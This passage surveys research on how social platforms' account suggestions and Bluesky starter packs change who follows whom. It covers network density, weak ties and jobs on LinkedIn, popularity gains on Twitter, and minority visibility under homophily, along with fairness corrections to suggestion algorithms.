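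The creator of a pack, rather than a ranking model, chooses which accounts to include, and has no formula to follow. *Who Belongs Together?* (Adleyba and Varol, 2026) examines how similar the accounts in a pack are, using embeddings of their posts. The analysis covered 2,718 packs that at least five people had joined, about 1% of those collected. Average similarity was 0.79 for two random accounts, 0.83 for two accounts on the same broad topic but in different packs, and 0.91 for two accounts in the same pack. Creators therefore seem to group accounts more narrowly than by a broad topic such as politics or medicine.

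List creators also seem to pick people like themselves. Their posts resembled those of the members, and mutual follows were more common between creators and members than between members and outsiders. Lists made by people can produce homophily, as learned models do.

Users who followed one member of a pack typically followed only a small fraction of the others. Adleyba and Varol propose that Bluesky suggest a pack to people who already follow some of its accounts. The pack's creator would choose the accounts, and Bluesky would automatically choose who sees the pack.

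In *Bootstrapping Social Networks*, Balduf, Sokoto and colleagues (2025) measured how many follows Bluesky's starter packs produced. Bluesky does not record when someone uses a pack, so they looked for bursts of follows and matched the accounts in each burst to the packs that existed that day. At their peak, packs accounted for up to 43% of daily follows. By the end of 2024, they had produced about 309 million follows, a fifth of all follows on the platform. Only 4.4% of users had pressed a pack's "follow all" button, an average of about 280 follows each. The count excludes users who picked individual accounts from a pack.

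About 94% of these follows were still in place at the end of the year, although many were only weeks old by then. People also used packs less for signing up than Bluesky had intended. About 60,000 people joined through a pack, compared with 1.1 million who used the button.

To estimate how being added to a pack affects follower growth, Balduf and colleagues compared accounts that had been added with similar accounts that had not, matching them on follower count, age, posts, likes and several other characteristics. In the first week, the added accounts gained 39% more new followers than the matched accounts, and after four weeks the difference had grown to 85%. People who created a pack gained 117% more after four weeks. Nearly all creators had included themselves in their own pack, and the 236 who left themselves out gained only 22% more.

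These differences are large, but nobody assigned accounts to packs at random. A journalist who breaks a major story may gain followers and a place in several packs in the same week, and matching on past activity cannot separate the story's effect on follower numbers from the packs' effect. Balduf and colleagues calculated that an unmeasured factor could triple an account's odds of inclusion without overturning the finding that packs have some effect, but the true effect could still be well below 85%.

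Pack creators can add an account without asking its owner, and some users complained that the resulting rush of followers disrupted their usual conversations. Others reported that creators of malicious packs included well-known accounts to make the packs look credible, and some creators asked for money in return for a place.

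## How suggestions change the ties people form

Balduf and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of Bluesky's starter packs from other causes of an account's popularity at the time. The same problem arises with a single suggestion. If Ana befriends a former classmate from the "People You May Know" box, she might otherwise have searched for his name a week later. The effect of suggestions on her network is the difference between the ties she forms when she sees them and those she would have formed without them, and nobody can observe both.

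### Counting the ties that suggestions add

Counting how often users press "follow" in a box of suggestions can overstate the effect of the suggestions, because users would have found some of those accounts anyway. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) found that only about a quarter of clicks on recommended products on Amazon happened because of the recommendation. The rest were "convenience clicks" by shoppers who would have reached the product anyway. The share could be quite different for suggested accounts, since someone who buys a camera knows to look for a case but may not know that an old colleague has joined Instagram.

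The count can also be too low. Ana may ignore a suggestion, remember the name and follow the account from its profile page days later. She may then find and follow other accounts through the new contact's posts. Each row of the invented figures below describes 10,000 similar users over one month.

| Situation | Follows from suggestions | Other follows | All follows | Added by suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
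| No suggestions | 0 | 6,000 | 6,000 | – |
| Suggestions replace some searches | 3,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Suggestions lead to further discoveries | 3,000 | 6,500 | 9,500 | 3,500 |

The platform records 3,000 follows from suggestions in both of the lower rows. To find out how many ties the suggestions added, it must compare users' total follows with those of similar users who received no suggestions. Assigning users at random is the surest way to make the two groups similar. The 16% rise in VK's experiment covers only friendships that began with a suggestion, so users' networks may have grown by less if some of these friendships replaced others.

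Randomized experiments can understate the effect of suggestions on a social network, because users in the two groups can befriend each other. Suppose suggestions lead each user who sees them to start two extra friendships with people spread evenly across the platform, and the platform shows them to a random half of its users. Those users would gain two friends through their own requests and, on average, one through other people's. Users without suggestions would also gain one on average, so the measured difference would be two. But if everyone received suggestions, each user would gain an average of four friends, two through their own requests and two through other people's.

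Effects on activity can spread in a similar way. In *Network Effects in Randomized Experiments*, Trencséni (2026) simulated networks in which users post more when their friends do. If a new feature leads each user to write one extra post, and each extra post prompts half a post among the poster's friends, a launch to everyone adds 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 posts per user. A standard experiment detects only about one of these, because the follow-on posts appear equally in the groups with and without the feature. Running the experiment for longer does not help. When the feature also adds ties, the experiment can miss most of the effect.

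*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that such spillovers generally push the effects measured in social media experiments towards zero. It recommends assigning each cluster of connected users to the same group, which narrowed the gap in Trencséni's simulations. Spillovers can also make an experiment exaggerate the gain from better suggestions. If people accept only so many friend requests, those from users with better suggestions may crowd out those from the comparison group.

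### The launch of "People You May Know"

Outside researchers cannot turn off a platform's suggestions for half its users, but they can compare the ties people formed before and after the platform introduced them. Malik and Pfeffer (2016), in *Identifying Platform Effects in Social Media Data*, did this for Facebook, which introduced "People You May Know" on March 26, 2008. They used dated friendships from Facebook's New Orleans network, which other researchers had collected from the roughly half of profiles they could see. Malik and Pfeffer fitted one curve to the days before the launch and another to the days after, then measured the gap between the curves at the launch date. The method assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without the launch.

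Before the launch, people in the data together made an average of 314 new friendships a day. Estimates of the increase after it ranged from 201 to 356 a day, or 64% to 113%. The estimate depended on the statistical model and, in one of the two models, on the number of days used to smooth the curves. People adding the same friends through a different button cannot explain the increase, because the data include friendships made by any route.

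Users might still have made the same friends later. Malik and Pfeffer cite an earlier analysis of these data by Zignani and colleagues, who measured how long each pair could have been friends before they connected. About 60% of the increase came from ties that had been possible for more than six months, and 20% from ties that had been possible for more than a year. People who had gone that long without connecting were probably not about to do so that week. But a backlog of old acquaintances eventually runs out, so the jump at launch is weak evidence of how many ties the feature added in a typical month afterwards. The backlog may also explain why the increase was so much larger than the 22% rise in new ties on Twitter after "Who to Follow" appeared in 2010.

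### Denser networks

The Facebook launch also changed which friendships formed. Just before the launch, two people who became friends already had about six friends in common on average. At the launch, this average jumped by 3.85, or 64%. The new average still included friendships formed without the new feature. If those made up half of all new friendships and still averaged six friends in common, the suggested friendships must have averaged about 14.

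Closing triangles makes a personal network denser, meaning that a larger share of the possible ties among a person's contacts exist. One would expect this when a system suggests friends of friends, and a shared contact also makes the user more likely to accept the suggestion.

Mosleh and colleagues isolated this second effect in their experiment on X, where a visible shared contact raised follow-backs by 35%. Their bots first followed active users, some of whom followed back. Suppose one of them is Ben. The bot he followed back then followed some of his other followers, who had no connection to the bot. Some of these people could see Ben on the bot's profile as a mutual contact, because he still followed it. For others, the researchers had first removed the tie by blocking and then unblocking Ben. In a further comparison, the follow came from an account that had never had a tie to Ben.

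For instance, if 20 out of 100 people would have followed back without the tie to the shared contact, 27 would do so with it. *Tendencies toward triadic closure* (2025) reports that the effect was larger for people who had interacted more with the shared contact, and that comparisons between groups suggest the visible cue caused it.

The experiment did not use a recommendation algorithm, so the 35% does not measure how many ties suggestions add. The result does mean that a platform can encourage closure in two ways, by suggesting accounts that share contacts with the user and then by showing those contacts beside the follow button.

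Other users can prompt closure too. Smith, Green and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent structures of attention on social media* that Twitter users who amplify someone else's posts cause some of their own followers to follow that person. A closed triangle is therefore poor evidence that the platform suggested the tie.

Aiello and Barbieri (2017), in *Evolution of Ego-networks in Social Media with Link Recommendations*, had better evidence because they could use Tumblr's own records. Their sample contained almost seven billion follows among 130 million public blogs. For follows made after January 2015, they counted a tie as suggested if Tumblr had shown the user that blog as a suggestion shortly before, and as spontaneous otherwise. This rule can misclassify ties, since some users click a suggestion only as a convenient way to follow a blog they would have followed anyway, and others see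 a suggestion but follow the blog later.

The median Jaccard similarity between the user and the followed blog was four times as high for suggested ties as for spontaneous ones. New contacts normally increase the average number of steps between members of a user's network, but a suggested contact increased it 5% less than a spontaneous one. Networks with at least one suggested contact were also more compact than entirely spontaneous networks of the same size, by 2% for networks of fewer than 50 accounts and by up to 10% for those of 200 or more. Spontaneous follows were far more likely than suggested ones to start a cluster with no ties to the user's other contacts.

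About 27% of Tumblr's suggested ties closed no triangle, because Tumblr had chosen those blogs only for their topics. The effect on network density therefore depends on how a platform finds accounts to suggest.

Aiello and Barbieri also asked whether suggestions make different people's networks more alike. They grouped users who had joined Tumblr less than 30 days apart and had first followed the same few blogs in the same order. In each group, they compared users whose next follow came from a suggestion with users whose next follow was spontaneous. Their measure of variety was 0 if everyone chose the same blog and 1 if everyone chose a different one. Across about 25,000 groups, the suggested follows were consistently more varied.

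Tumblr shuffles its suggestions each time the page loads, so two users with the same interests may see different blogs, all close to what they already follow. A user's network can therefore become more tightly connected while growing less like other people's. The comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment because users chose whether to accept a suggestion, and those who did may have been more adventurous to begin with. It also covered only one or two further choices per user, too few to show where their networks ended up.

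### Close and distant contacts

A platform can also choose suggestions from one part of a user's social circle or from several. In *An Experimental Study of Structural Diversity in Social Networks* (2020), Su, Kamath and colleagues tested the effect of this choice on a sample of 4.2 million people who joined Twitter during part of 2016. During sign-up, Twitter showed each newcomer a screen of suggestions based mainly on their phone and email contacts and the friends of those contacts.

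The researchers linked candidates who had similar sets of followers, which divided them into clusters. A cluster might contain a newcomer's colleagues, for example, and another might contain old school friends. About 500,000 newcomers, or 12%, had enough candidates in at least three clusters to take part. The researchers assigned them at random to four groups, and Twitter put a different set of 20 accounts at the top of each group's list:

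| Group | Accounts at the top of the list |
|---|---|
| High similarity | 20 from the largest cluster |
| Medium similarity | 10 from each of the two largest clusters |
| Low similarity | 7 from each of the two largest clusters and 6 from the third |
| Control | Twitter's usual suggestions |

Su and colleagues measured how similar two accounts were by dividing the number of followers the accounts shared by the square root of the product of their follower counts. Two accounts that each have 100 followers and share eight of them score 0.08. The researchers averaged this score over all pairs of accounts that a newcomer followed. Twitter's system supplied scores only for each account's 40 closest matches, and all other pairs counted as zero, so the averages are lower than the true values.

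About 2% of the participants followed exactly the 20 accounts at the top, many probably by pressing a "follow all" button. Among them, the average was 0.084 for people shown a single cluster and 0.051 for people shown three, and the gap persisted. But among newcomers who followed 30 accounts, the groups barely differed, because these people had mixed the promoted suggestions with others. A platform can therefore shape the whole starting network of someone who accepts every suggestion, but much of the difference disappears when users are more selective.

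Su and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether varied networks keep people on the platform. Outside the experiment, newcomers who followed a more varied set of accounts were more likely to return to Twitter 90 to 120 days after joining. Earlier studies had found similar patterns and suggested that variety makes a platform more useful. In the experiment, however, users who accepted all 20 suggestions returned at similar rates whichever set they had received, and they posted and liked about equally often. The results are uncertain enough that a difference of several percent in either direction is still possible.

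Another weakness of the retention comparison is that it covers only people who accepted all 20 accounts, and different kinds of people might have accepted different sets. Su and colleagues found no sign of this in the users' countries, languages, devices or email providers, and the share who accepted everything was between 1.8% and 2.1% in every group. Still, people who accept every suggestion are an unusual minority, so the result may not hold for newcomers who choose accounts one at a time.

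*A causal test of the strength of weak ties* (2022) analyses experiments on LinkedIn's "People You May Know" that involved over 20 million members between 2015 and 2019. LinkedIn randomly assigned members to different versions of the algorithm, some of which produced more ties to people with few mutual connections. The first round, in 2015, included over four million members, who made 19 million new ties. The second, in 2019, included more than 16 million members, who made about two billion.

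The researchers defined the strength of a tie by the overlap between two members' connections before the experiment:

$$\text{strength}(i,j)=\frac{M_{ij}}{D_i+D_j-M_{ij}-2}$$

Here M is the number of mutual connections and D is each member's total number of connections. The formula is almost the same as Jaccard similarity. Ties with below-median strength counted as weak, and those above the median as strong.

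The 2019 round of LinkedIn's experiments compared seven versions of its suggestion algorithm. Some led members to form more weak ties than the control version did, and others led them to form fewer. Three versions increased the total number of new ties, one reduced it, and the rest left it about the same. LinkedIn could therefore change the mix of weak and strong ties with or without changing the total. To limit spillovers between groups, the researchers counted only ties that members had started from a suggestion, so the results don't show whether members who formed more of these ties formed fewer in other ways.

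The researchers then tested whether these ties helped people find work. Members who accept many distant contacts may also be more ambitious, so comparing them with other members would be misleading. To avoid this, they used only the differences in ties that came from the random assignment. Suppose one version gives each member an average of one more weak tie than another, and 2 more members in every 1,000 then find a job through a connection. If the versions affect jobs only through these ties, each extra weak tie raises the chance of finding a job this way by 0.2 percentage points.

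The researchers could not see whether a contact had helped someone get a job, so they counted a job as coming through a tie if a member joined a company at least a year after the contact had reported working there, and the two had been connected for at least a year. In non-experimental comparisons, stronger ties went with more of these job moves. But in the experiment, the chance of a job move rose with the number of mutual connections up to about ten, then fell. When the researchers measured strength by how often two members exchanged messages after connecting, the weakest ties increased the chance of a job move most.

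Weak ties also led to more job applications overall, especially in industries that use a lot of software, while strong ties had more effect in less digital industries. Members who saw the suggestions were slightly younger than others and looked for work more actively, so the effects may be smaller among people settled in their jobs.

These results also mean that the version LinkedIn chose to show people affected their careers. According to Popular Science's *LinkedIn’s recent social research reveals what helps get people jobs*, the company's privacy policy allowed it to use personal data for research, but critics objected that it ran the experiments out of users' view. Michael Zimmer of Marquette University pointed out that some users seemed to have had better access to job opportunities than others.

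A platform can also encourage distant ties by changing what it shows about a suggested person. *Displaying Things in Common to Encourage Friendship Formation* (Sun and Taylor, 2019) reports a large randomized experiment that tested the effect of showing users what they shared with another person, such as a hometown, an employer or an interest. This encouraged friendships, especially between people who were otherwise different. Unlike a mutual friend, a shared hometown can connect a user to people well outside their friends' circles.

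The evidence that suggestions change personal networks is most direct for size, because the total number of new Facebook friendships, however they formed, jumped when suggestions appeared. It is unclear how much larger networks remain years later, since some of these ties would have formed eventually. Suggesting friends of friends also makes networks denser, though matching people by topic may not. The mix of close and distant contacts can shift either way, as it did on LinkedIn, depending on which accounts the platform suggests and how many the user accepts.

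## Which accounts and groups gain followers

Account suggestions can change which accounts are popular by adding millions of connections between users. Some of the best evidence comes from Twitter's launch of "Who to Follow" in 2010.

### Popular accounts on Twitter

*The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure* (Su, Sharma and Goel, 2016) compared the four weeks before Twitter launched its account recommendations with the four weeks after, excluding the launch week. Users made an average of 7.7 million new follows a day before the launch and 9.5 million after it. The rise was sudden, Twitter released no other major product at the time, and growth in the number of users did not explain it.

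The researchers then grouped accounts by their follower counts from a month before the launch. Accounts with up to 10,000 followers gained new ones about 15% faster than before, while those with over 100,000 gained them about 50% faster. Accounts of every size benefited, but the share of new follows that went to accounts with 10,000 followers or fewer fell from 75% to 71%. Popular accounts seldom follow back, and the share of new follows that eventually became mutual fell from 38% to 36%.

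An obvious explanation would be that Twitter suggested popular accounts out of all proportion to their size. To test this, Su and colleagues analysed a simple friend-of-friend method, a random walk of two steps from user x. They assumed that the network was random apart from each account's number of followers and follows. They proved that the walk ends at another account y with probability

$$\Pr(x\to y)=\frac{d_y}{|E|}\,(1-\varepsilon_x),\qquad \varepsilon_x=\frac{d_x/f_x}{|E|-1}$$

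Here d is an account's follower count, f is the number of accounts it follows, and |E| is the total number of follows in the network. The correction ε is tiny, about one in a million if x has as many followers as accounts it follows and the network contains a million follows. The probability is therefore almost exactly y's follower count divided by the total number of follows.

In a random network, the last step of the walk is equally likely to run along any of the |E| follows, so an account y with d followers receives d/|E| of the suggestions. With a million follows in the network, an account with 10,000 followers receives 1% of suggestions and an account with 100 followers receives 0.01%. The larger account gets a hundred times as many suggestions, but both get the same number per follower.

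Real networks are not random in this way, but Twitter's records came fairly close to the prediction. The researchers used records from a week in October 2015 because those from 2010 no longer existed. The number of suggestions per follower differed by a factor of two at most across accounts ranging from a handful of followers to over ten million. The largest accounts received fewer suggestions per follower than smaller ones, probably because Twitter had adjusted its system to make suggestions more varied.

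The theorem applies to a system that draws suggestions at random. A system that always shows the account with the most paths can favour popular accounts much more strongly. If 20 paths lead from Ana to Gil and 10 lead to Hana, a random draw weighted by the number of paths picks Gil two-thirds of the time, but a ranking puts him first every time.

### Why equal treatment favours large accounts

Proportional suggestions still help popular accounts more, because these accounts grow slowly without them. Before the launch, accounts with over a million followers grew by about 0.1% a day, and accounts with 100 to 1,000 followers grew by about 0.3%. Suppose suggestions add 0.05% a day to both:

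| Followers | Daily gain without suggestions | Added by suggestions | Increase in daily gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.5 | 17% |

Su and colleagues use 0.05% only as an illustration, but it produces increases close to those on Twitter. They also proved that larger accounts get a larger relative boost whenever natural growth rises less than proportionally with follower count and growth from suggestions rises proportionally.

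Even with suggestions, the large account in the table grows by only 0.15% a day, while the small one grows by 0.35%. On Twitter, too, the most popular accounts still had the lowest percentage growth after suggestions launched, although the suggestions made it harder for existing smaller accounts to catch up.

One likely cause of the slow natural growth is that a celebrity's followers have many followers in common. An account with a million followers had about ten million distinct followers of followers, or ten per follower, while an account with 1,000 followers had about a million, or 1,000 per follower. This mechanism may be weaker on Facebook, where the number of friends of friends rises almost in proportion to the number of friends, perhaps because friendships are mutual and Facebook limits each user to 5,000.

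Users also prefer suggestions of popular accounts. On Twitter in 2015, they accepted suggestions of the most popular accounts more than three times as often as the average suggestion. People may trust a name they recognise, or Twitter may have had more data with which to match popular accounts to the right users. These acceptance rates cannot simply be combined with the earlier growth rates, because tripling the 500 follows in the table would raise the large account's boost to 150%, far more than occurred on Twitter in 2010. The preference may also be weaker where people connect as friends, since a suggested account's number of friends hardly helped to predict acceptance on VK.

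The 2010 comparison covers only a few weeks, and some of the extra follows would have happened later anyway. It is also unclear what users would have done in the long run without "Who to Follow". They might have turned to published lists of popular accounts, which could have favoured celebrities even more.

An experiment at IBM supports the finding that friend-of-friend suggestions favour the popular. Daly, Geyer and Millen (2010), in *The network effects of recommending social connections*, compared four recommendation methods on the company's internal social network by showing each group of about 600 employees suggestions from only one method. According to Su and colleagues, popular employees gained disproportionately from the friend-of-friend method. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations*, add that employees accepted these suggestions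 most often but interacted least through the resulting connections. Ranking that favoured suggestions likely to lead to later activity might therefore have spread the gains differently.

### Effects that outlast the suggestions

Zhang and colleagues simulated the longer-term effects of suggestions, including what happens after a platform stops making them. Their network starts with 100 users. At each step, five newcomers join, befriend some of the strangers they meet, and then befriend some of those friends' friends. While suggestions are on, every user also receives one suggested friend per step and accepts half the time. The friend-of-friend version picks at random from the friends of a user's friends, leaving out anyone the user has already befriended.

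The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same number of ties and approaches 1 if a few people have nearly all of them. Friend-of-friend suggestions lowered the coefficient at first. Once the suggestions stopped, it rose sharply and became higher than in a network that had never had them.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Fifty users start with 10 friends each, and another 50 start with 30 each. Suggestions then give everyone 20 more. After the suggestions stop, 300 newcomers join and make 10 friends each. The example ignores any friends that older users gain from the newcomers.

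| Stage | Gini with suggestions | Gini without suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Older users gain 20 friends each | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Newcomers have joined | 0.34 | 0.18 |

In the simulation, suggestions first narrowed the relative gap among longer-standing users, then left all of them far ahead of newcomers. This later advantage over newcomers was smaller when users dropped an old tie each time they accepted a new one.

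The early fall in inequality may depend on how the simulated system chooses candidates. It is equally likely to suggest someone connected to the user by one path as someone connected by twenty, so it favours popular users less than Twitter's random walks did. Another version, which suggested people close to the user in an embedding, increased inequality during and after the period of suggestions.

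Suggested ties can also lead to further ties. Suppose a platform introduces Ana to Dev and then turns its suggestions off. Eva joins later, befriends Ana and meets Dev through her. Without the suggested tie, Eva would have had no path to Dev. In the simulation, ties like Eva's to Dev remained a constant share of the ties newcomers made through friends, even after the suggestions stopped. When Zhang and colleagues prevented newcomers from meeting people through suggested ties, the network returned more quickly to the course it would have taken without suggestions.

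These delayed effects make comparisons over long periods difficult, because a network also changes for other reasons. In the simulation, comparing the network before and after friend-of-friend suggestions would have made their effect on the share of closed triangles look about twice as large as it was. Su and colleagues studied Twitter over a short period, which limits this problem but leaves it unknown whether inequality there followed the same course as in the simulation.

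### How group size and homophily matter

Suggestions can also change the visibility of whole groups, such as women or younger users. Most research on this question uses simulated networks with a larger group, the majority, and a smaller one, the minority. In the model that Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Inequality and Inequity in Network-based Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*, proposed, user i follows account j with probability

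$$P(i\to j)=\frac{h_{ij}\,d_j}{\sum_l h_{il}\,d_l}$$

Accounts with a higher follower count, d, are more attractive. Each group also has a homophily value, h, between 0 and 1, which applies to accounts in its own group, while 1 − h applies to accounts in the other group. A group is neutral when h is 0.5, homophilic (preferring its own members) when h is higher, and heterophilic (preferring the other group) when h is lower.

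The table applies this formula to a network where 20% of users belong to the minority. All users follow the same number of accounts and start with the same number of followers. The last column shows how often a two-step random walk from a random user ends at a minority account, as a rough guide to what a friend-of-friend system would suggest.

| Majority's homophily | Minority's homophily | Minority's share of follows | Minority's share of suggestions |
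|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 15% | 12% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 6% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 26% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 17% | 18% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 41% | 32% |

The majority's preferences matter most because its members make 80% of the follows. If the majority is homophilic, the minority receives less than its 20% share, even when minority members strongly prefer one another. Espín-Noboa and colleagues found the same pattern when they ranked simulated accounts with PageRank and with Twitter's 2013 method. Minorities were under-represented among the top-ranked accounts if the majority was homophilic and over-represented if it was heterophilic. For PageRank, the majority's homophily was about twice as important as the minority's in predicting this representation, and the minority's size mattered much less than either.

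When the majority is neutral, whether the minority gains depends on whom its own members follow. Majority users follow minority accounts in proportion to their number. Members of a homophilic minority also direct many of their follows to each other, which raises the minority's share to 26%. Members of a heterophilic minority mostly follow the majority without attracting extra follows from it, so the minority's share is 17%.

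Suggestions can push these shares further from 20% or bring them closer. When both groups are homophilic, a majority user's contacts are mostly from the majority, and so are the contacts of those contacts, which reduces the minority's share from 15% to 12%. When both are heterophilic, majority users follow many minority accounts, but the people they reach through those accounts are mostly from the majority, so the minority's share falls from 41% to 32%.

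A longer list of suggestions is unlikely to correct under-representation. In simulations by Espín-Noboa and colleagues, a minority that was under-represented in the top 5% of accounts often remained so until the list included about 80% of the network. When users preferred popular accounts regardless of group, a few accounts came to dominate but both groups received their fair share of high ranks, so popularity alone did not cause the under-representation.

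The model was the best match for links between political blogs and between Wikipedia pages about US politicians. A simpler model, in which only popularity mattered, was a better match for citations among physicists and retweets on Twitter.

### Men and women on Instagram

Ana-Andreea Stoica and colleagues at Columbia University examined the effect of homophily in Instagram data from before the platform suggested friends of friends. *How Social Networking Sites May Discriminate Against Women* (Martineau, 2018) reports that 54% of the roughly 550,000 users were women. Men were 1.2 times as likely to like or comment on another man's photo as on a woman's, while women were only 1.1 times as likely to respond to another woman's photo as to a man's.

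Women made up 48% of the accounts with at least ten connections. The researchers calculated which accounts two common methods would have suggested. Among accounts that would have received at least ten suggestions, women made up 36% with Adamic-Adar and 30% with a two-step random walk. Among the 0.1% of accounts that would have been suggested most, they made up 26% and 28%, respectively. Men were the smaller but more homophilic group here, so they gained as the homophilic minority in the table did.

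No Instagram user saw these suggestions, so the figures do not show whom people would have followed. Likes and comments may also reflect the appeal of the photos. Even a small difference in quality between men's and women's photos could affect the result, as a reader of The Morning Paper's *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks* (2018) objected. The difference in homophily remained after the researchers accounted for how much people posted, but this does not rule out a difference in photo quality.

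Stoica and colleagues also analysed a mathematical model of a growing network with a red minority and a blue majority. Each newcomer chooses an account at random or copies someone else's follow, and copying favours popular accounts. If the chosen account belongs to the other colour, the newcomer may reject it and choose again. The minority's share of ties settles below its share of users. If some newcomers instead find accounts through an algorithm that takes a two-step random walk through the network, the minority's share settles even lower. Without a bias between the colours, the walk would not disadvantage either group, so in this model the algorithm amplifies an existing bias.

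### Repeated rounds of suggestions

*Link recommendations* (Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues, 2022) simulated how suggestions and follows affect each other over time in a network of 1,000 accounts, 30% of which belonged to a minority. In each of 30 rounds, every user followed their top suggestion and dropped one existing follow at random, so the total number of follows stayed constant. The researchers measured the minority's visibility as its share of the top 10% of accounts by PageRank.

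Researchers compared five methods of suggesting accounts. Three of them follow paths through the network: personalized PageRank, Twitter's 2013 method and a count of two-step paths. In most networks, these three changed the minority's visibility very little. They reduced it when both groups were heterophilic (tending to connect with the other group) and when both had a homophily (tendency to connect within their own group) of 0.8. When the minority's homophily was 0.9 and the majority's was 0.7, the minority's visibility increased. Another method, which suggested users who followed the same accounts, had the largest effects, increasing the minority's visibility in some networks and reducing it in others.

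The minority did not always become more visible when its members followed each other more. When both groups were heterophilic, meaning that users tended to follow people in the other group, the path-based methods increased the share of minority users' follows that went to other minority users, but the minority lost places in the top 10%.

Four of the five methods also made follower counts more unequal. The fifth, Node2Vec, reduced inequality. It is an embedding method that places accounts near each other if they appear together on random walks. Ferrara and colleagues suggest that it had this effect because an account's neighbors in the embedding are not necessarily popular. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites this simulation as an example of how a seemingly neutral goal, such as accurate prediction, can have unintended effects on fairness as a network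 changes.

In *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems*, Fabbri, Croci and colleagues (2021) used a more realistic network, based on data from 500,000 users of Tuenti, a Spanish social network. They changed some group labels and ties to produce groups with the size and homophily they wanted. In each of 20 rounds, a random fifth of users each received three suggestions and accepted one on average. The researchers measured exposure as the share of all suggestions that pointed to minority accounts.

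A homophilic minority received more than its share of suggestions, and this advantage grew from round to round. A heterophilic minority received slightly less than its share. The effects were strong with SALSA and with a method that learned from patterns in users' follows, and much weaker with Adamic-Adar. The rule by which simulated users accepted suggestions made little difference, although none of the rules let them prefer their own group. *The Effect of Homophily on Disparate Visibility of Minorities* (Fabbri, Bonchi and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study of a single round, also found that homophily could raise or lower a group's visibility.

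Fabbri, Croci and colleagues conclude that a minority's homophily determines how quickly its exposure changes, and its size determines how much. But their description of the detailed results reverses these roles, so it is safer to conclude only that both affect the change in exposure.

A group's gain in exposure may reach very few of its members. In one network with a small minority whose members tended to connect with each other, the most popular 1% of minority accounts received over 75% of the group's exposure after five rounds. An ordinary member could therefore become harder to find even as the minority as a whole gained. The learned method contributed to this concentration even though, like Node2Vec, it represents accounts as embeddings (lists of numbers). Replacing paths with embeddings therefore does not guarantee more equal suggestions.

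Some of these results depend on details of the simulation. Zhang and colleagues tested a homophilic minority and a heterophilic majority, and found that friend-of-friend suggestions helped the majority more. Many of the minority accounts two steps from a majority user were already that user's friends, so the system could not suggest them, and the accounts left to suggest were more often from the majority. When the researchers used embeddings instead, the homophilic minority gained, as in the Tuenti simulations.

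### Corrections and their costs

A platform can try to correct unequal visibility by changing the data a model learns from, the way it scores accounts or the finished list. Changing the finished list is called re-ranking. Suppose Ana's list of ten suggestions includes one minority account, and the target is two. The platform removes the lowest-scoring majority account and adds the highest-scoring minority account that missed the list. Suppose Ana had a 4% chance of following the removed account and has a 3% chance of following the added one. If the original list would have produced 0.6 follows on average, the swap lowers that to 0.59, a loss of less than 2%. The loss is larger if the platform must replace more accounts or if the next minority candidates are much poorer matches.

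Research on recommending items, such as products or courses, has found that making lists fairer to providers makes them only slightly less effective. Gómez, Boratto and Salamó adjusted lists so that providers from different continents received a fairer share of places and fairer positions, and reported a negligible loss in effectiveness. *Interplay between Upsampling and Regularization for Provider Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2020) describes a correction during training that adds examples involving minority providers and penalizes unequal relevance scores. This also made the lists fairer with a negligible loss in effectiveness. Account suggestions may be different, because their effects build up over repeated rounds.

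Other corrections change the random walks themselves. If Ana has nine majority contacts and one minority contact, an ordinary walk from her moves to the minority contact 10% of the time. FairWalk first chooses between the two groups with equal probability, then chooses a contact within that group, so it moves to the minority contact 50% of the time. CrossWalk gives more weight to ties near the boundary between groups, which makes walks more likely to cross it.

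In *Enhancing Structural Minority Visibility in Link Recommendations*, Potka, Li and colleagues compared such methods on real networks over repeated rounds of simulated suggestions. They defined the minority as the members of the smallest tightly connected communities, whatever their age or gender. Some methods hardly changed the minority's visibility, while others increased it so much that the researchers thought majority users might stop using the suggestions. CrossWalk was among the methods that often increased it too much.

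Their own method, MinWalk, makes a smaller change. Suppose a minority makes up 15% of a network of 1,000 accounts but holds only five of the top 100 places. MinWalk changes the weights of the ties of the ten lowest-ranked majority accounts in the top 100, so that walks through them reach minority accounts more often. This is meant to bring the minority up to 15 places while leaving most of the network alone.

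Interventions meant to improve fairness in the short term may reduce it later. Zhang and colleagues cite *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems* among the studies in which this happened.

Researchers also disagree about what a correction should aim for. In the Instagram data, women were 54% of users, 48% of accounts with at least ten connections, and 30% to 36% of the accounts the algorithms would have suggested most often. Espín-Noboa and colleagues use proportional representation as their standard, which would require 54%, but they note that the right standard depends on the application. Augustin Chaintreau, senior author on the Instagram study, told Martineau that he wanted algorithms to correct only their own tendency to magnify existing bias, which would imply a target closer to 48%.

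Su and colleagues question whether suggestion systems should be judged against a network's natural growth. Users accepted suggestions of popular accounts more often, perhaps because they wanted to follow them, and a system that imitated natural growth would not necessarily serve users better. Acceptance rates are not a neutral standard either, because people can favour their own group when they decide whom to follow.

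A target for a group also does not determine which of its members benefit. A platform could fill 54% of its suggestions with women by showing everyone the same few female celebrities.

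## How a new tie changes the messages a user sees

When Ana accepts a suggestion, the new account's posts compete with those of everyone else she follows. In a chronological feed, an account's share depends only on how much it posts relative to the others. Suppose Ana already follows 50 accounts that each post four times a day, and the new account posts 50 times a day. It then supplies 50 of her 250 daily posts, or 20%, although it is only one of 51 accounts. If it posted four times a day like the others, it would supply about 2%.

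The number of new ties can therefore be a poor guide to how much a feed changes. If Ana instead followed ten suggested accounts that each post once a week, she would follow a fifth more accounts, but their posts would make up less than 1% of her feed.

Ana probably won't read all 250 posts. If she reads 50 of them, spread evenly over the day, about ten will come from the new account, and she will read ten fewer from her older contacts. An account that posts many messages just before she opens the app can also fill the top of a chronological feed.

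### Followed accounts in an algorithmic feed

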